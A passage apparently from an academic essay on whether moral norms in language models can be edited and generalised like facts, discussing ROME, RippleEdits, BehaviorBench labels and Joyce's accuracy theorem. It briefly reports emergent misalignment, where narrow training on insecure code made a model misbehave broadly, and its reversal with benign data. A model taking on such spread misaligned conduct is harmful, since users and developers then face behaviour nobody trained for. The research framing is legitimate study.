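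Stating the norm would remove only part of this uncertainty. If a developer trains a model to keep users' secrets, people will disagree about whether that covers a secret about a planned crime, or one that a user's doctor urgently needs to know. RippleEdits can rely on Wikidata for facts, but no comparable database exists for norms. Moral benchmarks usually have only their designers' labels, with no equivalent of a legal system's courts to settle disputed cases.

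In one BehaviorBench scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The benchmark labels refusal as the good action, although it classifies the case as highly ambiguous. If a model's answer changed from refusal to agreement, the benchmark would record a decline, but someone who thinks the doctor should agree would see an improvement.

One argument for coherence may also not apply to norms, because Joyce's accuracy theorem covers moral judgments only if they can be true or false, which philosophers dispute. There is still a practical reason for consistency, because nobody can obey rules that both require and forbid the same act.

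The parallel with facts is closest for ROME, which works the same way on facts and norms. Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about methods like ROME because it comes from thousands of examples and many training steps, whereas ROME makes one calculated change for one statement. But it does show that conduct, like factual knowledge, can change well outside the area the training data covers.

### When the norm is a good one

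Broad generalisation looks like a fault in these experiments mainly because the conduct was bad. A developer who teaches a model to be honest about its mistakes in code would be pleased if it also became honest about medicine and money. Training can't include every situation, so a model that applied good norms only to cases like its examples would be unsafe.

Some evidence suggests that good conduct spreads too. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to fully reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, and they report that the benign data can be unrelated to alignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models may benefit from learning the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself. Reasons could help determine which cases a norm covers, much as the educational purpose did for insecure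 code.

But reversing misalignment may be easier than teaching a new norm, because GPT-4o was already well behaved before the harmful training. Models that learned from correct advice also started out well behaved, so they had little room to improve. A stronger test would be to teach the model a good norm it lacks, using examples from one area, and then check whether it follows that norm in others. The benevolent edits by Huang and colleagues are closer to this test, although their success depends on the benchmark's labels.

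This reading need not conflict with minimal change. If the norm is honesty, it applies to medical advice, so a change there counts as propagation. The conflict arises when training improves conduct that the norm doesn't cover, for example if training on careful car maintenance makes a model kinder to lonely users. Minimal change counts that as an error, but few developers would want to undo it. They would object if a narrow exception spread in the same way. For example, a hospital might want a model to discuss lethal doses with its pharmacists without becoming more casual about drugs with everyone else.
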